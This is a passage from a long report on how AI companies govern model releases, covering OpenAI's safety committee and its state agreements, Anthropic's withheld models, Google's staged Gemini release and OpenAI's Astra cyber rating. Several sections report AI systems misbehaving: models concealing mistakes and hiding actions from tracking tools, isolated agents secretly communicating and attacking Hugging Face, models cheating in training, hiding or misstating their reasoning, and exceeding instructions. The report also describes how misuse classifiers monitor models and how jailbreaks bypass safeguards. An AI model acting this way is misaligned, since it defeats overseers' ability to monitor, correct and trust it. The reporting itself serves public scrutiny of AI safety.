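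No outsider could have forced OpenAI to decide differently in April 2025, and OpenAI alone decided what its later promises meant. State officials have since tried to change that. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more testing against "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. In its complaint, Arizona calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and accuses the company of concealing the features that make it so, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The states want courts to impose penalties and order changes to how ChatGPT works, but they have not yet proved their allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another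 legal challenge* (2026).

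## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its agreements with two attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of a few directors from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, has the power to halt a release. On paper, it could have stopped the flattering update to GPT-4o, even though the staff who had doubts about it could not. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep that power.

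### From advice to a veto

The committee began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that its board had formed the SSC to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. The first recommendations were due in 90 days. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman.

Altman's seat on the committee was an obvious weakness, because he was helping to review his own company's decisions. Fortune (2024) pointed out that weeks earlier he had dismantled OpenAI's safety team, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company. The committee then gained two members with relevant expertise. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, joined in June. OpenAI later announced that Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University,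 had also joined.

On September 15, 2024, the nonprofit's directors signed a written consent, a resolution adopted without a meeting, that set out the committee's authority over how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee could now delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee.

### Why the attorneys general had a say

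State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit that holds charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after learning that OpenAI planned to restructure.

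Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI staff and advocacy groups that had urged both attorneys general to block the restructuring, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. The plan would have left the SSC without a company to oversee.

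In May 2025, under pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) mentioned unresolved disagreements over the scope of his office's power and over whether California or Delaware law applied, but did not argue either point.

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan". The two officials had bargaining power because OpenAI needed these assurances to complete the restructuring. They lost much of it once the deal closed, so the wording of the agreements matters.

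### What OpenAI agreed to

The California memorandum contains four main promises about the committee:

- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.
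- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The company must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

The Delaware commitments contain the same power to halt a release and the same rule for directors.

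The second promise closes a gap in OpenAI's safety framework, whose thresholds cover only the dangers its drafters anticipated. A committee with this power could have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update solely because testers were uneasy about it, but only if it had heard about their unease. OpenAI does not say in its accounts of the episode whether the committee had.

Normally, a company director can argue that a delay would cost too much revenue or let a competitor get ahead. Under the third promise, an OpenAI director must leave shareholders' losses out of any decision on a safety question. The director could still argue that a delay would harm the mission, perhaps because a less careful company would reach the market first. That argument may be sincere, but it can lead to the same decision as the forbidden argument about shareholders' losses, and an outsider would struggle to tell which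 argument had decided the matter.

### How an attorney general could enforce them

According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general agreed not to object as long as OpenAI meets the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court. The strength of their case would depend on what went wrong.

If the committee halted a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit could enforce its contract or remove the company's directors. Bonta could also sue in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides have agreed to resolve disputes under the memorandum. His case would be fairly simple, because he could show that OpenAI had promised the committee a veto and then ignored it.

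The memorandum gives Bonta no power to halt a dangerous model himself if the committee reviews it and lets it through. He or Jennings would have to argue in court that the nonprofit's directors had breached their legal duties, for example by approving the launch for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could intervene on this ground "in principle". Such a case would be hard to win, because courts are generally reluctant to second-guess directors who acted in good faith. A committee that studied the evidence carefully and reached the wrong answer may not have breached any duty.

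The attorneys general would also have to find out what had happened. The California memorandum provides for regular meetings with the company's senior managers and with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC. Bonta may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. Nothing requires OpenAI to tell him when or why the SSC approves a model. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms, whereas California's SB 53 penalises developers for violating their own published frameworks.

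In November 2025 the coalition suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to document its reasons when it makes each important decision. A written record would make it much easier to check whether the members had considered only the mission. It would also make a careless approval harder to defend.

### The unpublished contract

OpenAI had to give Bonta's office the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, but by September 2026 it had published neither the contract nor the written consent of September 2024. Outsiders know the consent mainly from one sentence that the attorneys general quoted. The memorandum describes the approval right only as "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. Without knowing that practice, outsiders can't tell how much the phrase covers.

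The memorandum includes both a right to approve launches and a power to halt them, which can differ in practice. A launch that needs the committee's approval cannot go ahead while members are still waiting for information, whereas a launch the committee can only halt may proceed until members object, which requires them to know about it and act in time. A TechCrunch report carried by InternetUA described the committee as having the final say on new models. But the public does not know which launches need the committee's approval, for example whether every update to ChatGPT does or only major new models.

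The meaning of "safety and security" is also uncertain. The attorneys general took the term to include everything the SSC's members decide in that role, which is partly circular because the unpublished documents define what the members may decide.

The committee might also have no direct power over a launch by a partner, like the one in India. The published sentence from the consent covers OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is not one of them. OpenAI's contracts could require partners to accept the committee's decisions, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether they do.

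OpenAI can also make material changes to the committee's authority without Bonta's consent, as long as it notifies him first. He could still argue in court that a change broke the promise that the committee would "continue to have" its power. This may matter soon, because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the share sale.

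### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

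Kolter's testimony under oath that directors of the nonprofit had delayed the company's products partly answers a criticism from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. When the restructuring closed, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The requests for data are also encouraging, because they suggest that the committee does not always accept the first results it gets, and that a launch waits while it asks questions.

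But his testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. The public doesn't know which models were delayed, why, for how long, or at what cost. Two formal requests could be a lot or very few, depending on how many launches the committee reviewed. OpenAI released many models in the roughly 20 months between the committee gaining the power to delay releases and Kolter's testimony.

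The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accepted that the committee had the last word, which would be a good sign, or it may mean that they agreed easily because the delays were short and did the company little harm. Holding back a major model for months while a competitor launched its own would be a harder test of the veto, and nothing in Kolter's reported remarks shows that this has happened. OpenAI was also a defendant at the trial and benefited from testimony that its safety oversight worked.

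The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised doubts about what the committee is told. According to the coalition, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later.

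OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee the investigation. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. These were decisions about testing, so a veto over releases would not have applied. But the committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, and it could have required stronger safeguards if it had known about the problem. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

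### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

The coalition acknowledges that the committee has used its power, but doubts that the committee can use it well. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It had made its first full-time hires that March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

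At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit doesn't need its own laboratory to oversee the company, but the committee needs people who can read a test report and notice what the company failed to test. Without them, the committee depends on the managers whose decisions it is meant to review.

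The memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the personnel, research and access to models that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the committee could have a full-time staff if that board insisted on one.

The overlap between the two boards is a problem. When the coalition published its review, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also lead companies that buy OpenAI's products.

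A director who serves on both boards has to ignore shareholders' interests when deciding whether a model is safe, but consider them when the company discusses revenue. OpenAI must give these directors annual training on their separate duties. The training may help them recognise a conflict, but it cannot remove the pressure of planning a launch in one role and judging its safety in the other.

The nonprofit has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this interest could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The shares would also fund the nonprofit's charitable work, so even a director with no personal stake could see a public benefit in faster growth. The mission-only rule matters most here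 because it requires directors to disregard the money even when it would go to charity.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave OpenAI one year to find a second nonprofit director who did not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 the coalition complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

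Christiano is well qualified to question OpenAI's staff. From 2017 to 2021 he led the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded a nonprofit alignment research group and worked for the US government on testing frontier models. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

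In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

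By that standard, his appointment is a promising change to the committee's membership but does not yet show that the committee makes better decisions. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, described the appointment as the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. That is a fair description of the whole board, but the effect on the committee may be larger. The Foundation's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as members, but if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, two of the committee's five members are now independent of the company's board, up from one in four.

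Christiano needs less help to understand the evidence, but he is another part-time member, so his expertise does not solve the staffing problem either. The four outside groups that began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026 could make up for some of the missing staff if their findings reach the committee directly.

The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and the coalition expected the first around the end of October 2026. The coalition asked OpenAI to include how often the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. By early December there was no sign of the report. The memorandum does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI could publish one that hardly mentions the committee.

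### A public promise with private decisions

The agreements give the committee's veto some legal backing, because the two attorneys general would have grounds to sue if OpenAI abolished the committee, moved it into the for-profit company or ignored its orders. This is an improvement on 2022, when Microsoft could bypass a safety board and no outside authority had an agreement to enforce.

OpenAI still largely polices its own safety decisions. The committee chooses when to object, gets most of its evidence from the company, and does not have to explain an approval to anyone outside. An attorney general can defend a veto the committee has used, but can do little if the committee fails to use it. That failure is the more likely problem, since a company whose directors sit on both boards will seldom need to defy its own committee.

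OpenAI could make the arrangement considerably stronger without a new law. It could publish the contract, give the committee its own staff, and, once a model has been released, disclose any formal delay and the reasons for it, with necessary redactions. Kolter has already told a court that there were two such delays, so naming the models would be a small further step.

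## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview and later models

OpenAI's safety committee can, on paper, overrule managers who want to release a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, managers make most release decisions themselves. The company says it held back a finished model in 2022, another in early 2026 and others that autumn.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels until it had strong enough safety measures, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

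The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees this process. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a small independent body that elects directors. Anthropic designed it so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

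Anthropic's safety staff can take their concerns to Amodei, who can stop a launch. In February 2025, days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he received a Slack message saying that senior members of the safety team were worried. They feared that without the right safeguards, the model could help people create bioweapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. But Amodei was also under pressure to go ahead with the release because competitors were hurrying out their own models.

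Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

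The company also blamed slow government action and argued that one firm might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that says it is "currently not possible" to stop the most capable hacking organisations from stealing a model's weights.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and issues a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. These documents give outsiders more information, but the company calls the goals "nonbinding". In version 3.1 that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This freedom is less valuable to the public than a duty to pause, because Anthropic can choose not to pause.

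The board and the Trust did gain a larger part in some decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, both must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Version 3.2 also lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These powers are narrower than the OpenAI committee's power to halt any release.

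Anthropic, like OpenAI, can loosen its own rules. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, because he worried about the consequences and wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and such a race began.

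TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but "not totally clear-cut". The delay is good evidence that he was willing to give up money, but weaker evidence that one company can slow the industry by holding back a model, since a competitor took the market within months.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

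In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The company's tests had shown that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into software. The model found thousands of serious ones, and 99% had not yet been fixed, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

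Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In a test on the Firefox web browser, it produced a working exploit 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous model.

Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2. OpenAI mostly relied on a forecast of what people might do with fluent text, while Anthropic had measured a dangerous ability directly and could compare it with the previous model's. Timing also mattered, because if Anthropic had released the model at once, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while software companies were still fixing them.

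The Post Millennial, citing the model's system card, reported that Mythos Preview also sometimes tried to conceal mistakes during testing, and that in one case it exploited a computer system and then hid its actions from tracking tools. Anthropic found such behaviour in only a limited number of interactions.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, coordinated their work through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic donated $100 million in credits to use the model. It later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

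This approach gives defenders a head start, but it also leaves everyone outside the programme dependent on those inside it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a large gap between private and public models might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, because it would give defenders the greatest advantage. But it warns that the strategy would be costly and require discipline, and that delays could make matters worse if public models later became much more capable all at once.

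The head start also depends on preventing others from using the model. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. A restricted release is still safer than an open one if a few outsiders gain access, but Anthropic could not assume that only its chosen partners had used the model.

### From one model to two

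Before a general release, Anthropic needed safeguards to stop ordinary users from accessing the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June 2026, it addressed this by offering two versions of a newer model. The public version, Fable 5, had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Bloomberg (2026) described the public version as lacking access to the cybersecurity capabilities.

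Fable 5 still had the underlying ability, so public safety depended on its safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable 5 could pose similar risks if users found an easy jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 that same month.

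The safeguards also caused trouble for legitimate users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic apologised after a backlash over silent downgrades in Fable 5 and admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Limiting a model's answers can make it safer, but users who aren't told about the limits can't judge whether to rely on it.

In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and he had an interest in showing that caution had set Anthropic back. But four months is a long time in an industry where, as he later wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

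The estimate also shows that the delay began about two months before the public knew about it, so outsiders could not examine the decision during that time.

### The decisions disclosed on 30 November

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed new AI laws and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. Two of the company's decisions concerned existing models.

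Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (both quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also delayed the full internal rollout of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

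A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic published plans in 2024 for one set of classifiers to check requests and answers in real time, updating their assessment while the model is still writing. A slower system looks for anything they missed, using a model that takes little compute to scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. When staff discover a new jailbreak, they retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

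A classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. Suppose one dangerous request in a thousand gets through. That may do little harm if the model can only repeat what is in a textbook, but a single failure could be serious if the model can write a working attack on a hospital's computers. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more legitimate requests from security researchers. This makes the company's explanation for the pause plausible, although outsiders cannot test classifiers on models they don't have.

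Anthropic made two other changes that did not stop any release. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

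Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would stop AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

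The release pause is separate from the six weeks and has no announced length, because it lasts until the classifiers improve. Some coverage confused the two, including Johnson's article, which describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model.

### Which models Anthropic is holding

Anthropic had launched several models that autumn, though Amodei's statement could give the impression that it had stopped releasing them altogether. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentioned both the pause and the updates to Mythos and Fable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported more precisely that the company had put off the general release of "some" frontier models, but didn't name them.

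| Model | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic released it on 22 September |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic released them on 9 November |
| "Model 2" | Anthropic uses it internally and said in August that it had no plans to release it |
| Unnamed new frontier models | General release on hold until misuse classifiers improve |
| One unnamed frontier model | Anthropic limited its internal use, and may or may not have lifted the limit |
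| The next model | Pretraining due to begin in January 2027 at the earliest |

Model 2 was probably not one of the held models, because the evidence suggests that Anthropic never planned to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

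The held models are therefore probably newer and more capable than Fable 5.2. Amodei's reference to "more capable models" supports this, but he did not say when the pause began. Anthropic may have imposed it after 9 November, or earlier with an exception for models it considered safe enough. Such an exception would make the pause much narrower than it sounds.

### What employees feared

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

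One unreleased Anthropic model was already well known. A company mathematician had used a "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mills does not say whether this version was among the models Anthropic had planned to launch.

Her sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But she has enough sources that the report is hard to dismiss as one person's complaint, and Amodei soon confirmed that some launches were on hold.

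Amodei blamed classifiers, which guard against people misusing a model, but Mills's sources among the employees were worried about controlling the model itself. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a higher score, sometimes by getting around its safety restrictions. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

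A better misuse classifier might block a user's request for a cyberattack, but it would do little about a model that deceived the staff monitoring it. The limit on internal use addresses the employees' fear more directly because it came with better monitoring and controls. If the fear is justified, Anthropic could meet its standard for classifiers and resume releases without having solved the harder problem of deception.

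Some people inside and outside the companies have suggested keeping the strongest models internal and selling only products built with them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models had shown this in July. Anthropic had also paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations that summer after its models took unauthorised actions during tests.

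### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay it announced. The public never saw the original start date for pretraining and will not see the actual one. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the share sale. On this account, Anthropic lost little of what it could sell that autumn and gained a reputation for restraint.

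Anthropic's share price does not show whether the decisions were costly. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Tech Trenches acknowledges that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the announcement.

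Anthropic's account has some outside support. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But the passage concerns pretraining, so it doesn't confirm which finished models Anthropic held back, or why.

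Anthropic also let staff from METR, an outside organization that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, examine internal data and interview employees between 12 August and 29 October. The METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought about 80% of the increase probably came from the company's own use of AI.

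METR's findings make Amodei's concern about speed more credible, but they do not verify the release pause. METR finished its work a month before he announced the pause, and it studied a different question. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi welcomed the decision to let evaluators in but complained that they had not received the full "employee-like access" Anthropic had promised, partly because the company wanted to protect its intellectual property.

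Evaluators could still provide a useful check. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people working inside Anthropic. The company could let them publish the date it paused each launch, the classifier scores that led to the pause and the scores it required before resuming. They could do this without revealing how the models work. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a public body to have the power to stop unsafe models.

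### Google's two-week restriction on Gemini 4 Argon

Google also restricted a powerful model that autumn, but for a much shorter time. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and offered it first to members of its Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to Google's cybersecurity tools. The programme had more than 650 partners, according to Inc. Russia. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google turned off the model's cybersecurity restrictions for them.

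Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, gave safety as the reason, writing that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards. Google was working on four areas: misuse, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and the sealed environments used for testing. It also took part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release.

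Argon had already helped defenders by finding a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw could expose patients' personal information, and Google said that earlier frontier models had missed it. Like Mythos Preview, Argon was valuable to the people who received it first because of the same ability that made it dangerous.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to safety the same day, so outsiders had no time to study it before the wider release. Consumers needed a paid subscription, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

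This restricted release was closer to a planned stage of the launch than to a refusal. Google had said from the start that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks was enough time to fix problems that early testers found quickly, but the delay did Google little harm. Free users still had to wait after the company had judged the model safe enough to sell.

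## GPT-6 Astra released with limits, GPT-6.1 Astra not released

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most advanced hacking functions. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the highest danger level in its own rules. Later that month OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest about its work and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

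### High, Critical and the people who decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the ability of models to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one.

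In hacking, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

Before releasing a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI must secure it against theft and have safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before many staff use it. The framework lists no safeguards for a model with Critical hacking ability, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

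The Safety Advisory Group bases its advice on one report about what a model can do and another about how well its safeguards work. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them. The framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group can therefore warn against a release but cannot veto it. Management holds that power and, above it, so do the board and its Safety and Security Committee.

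The rules also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI was still securing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack when new test results for Astra arrived. On 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

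OpenAI acted before it had finished its own tests. This was sensible, because the Critical threshold covers danger during development as well as after release. If the company had waited for a firm answer, it would have run a possibly Critical model under the old controls for almost four more weeks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described several overlapping pauses that summer. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

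Some Astra training continued under the new rules, while a "significant number" of projects remained paused. OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving projects to the more secure systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. When a serious alert comes in, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

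Most of this concerned training and testing, but it also affected the launch. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It did not give the original release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

### Two days from the Critical rating to release

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, about seven months after it first treated a model as High. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also produced working attacks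 on a well-defended browser and operating system.

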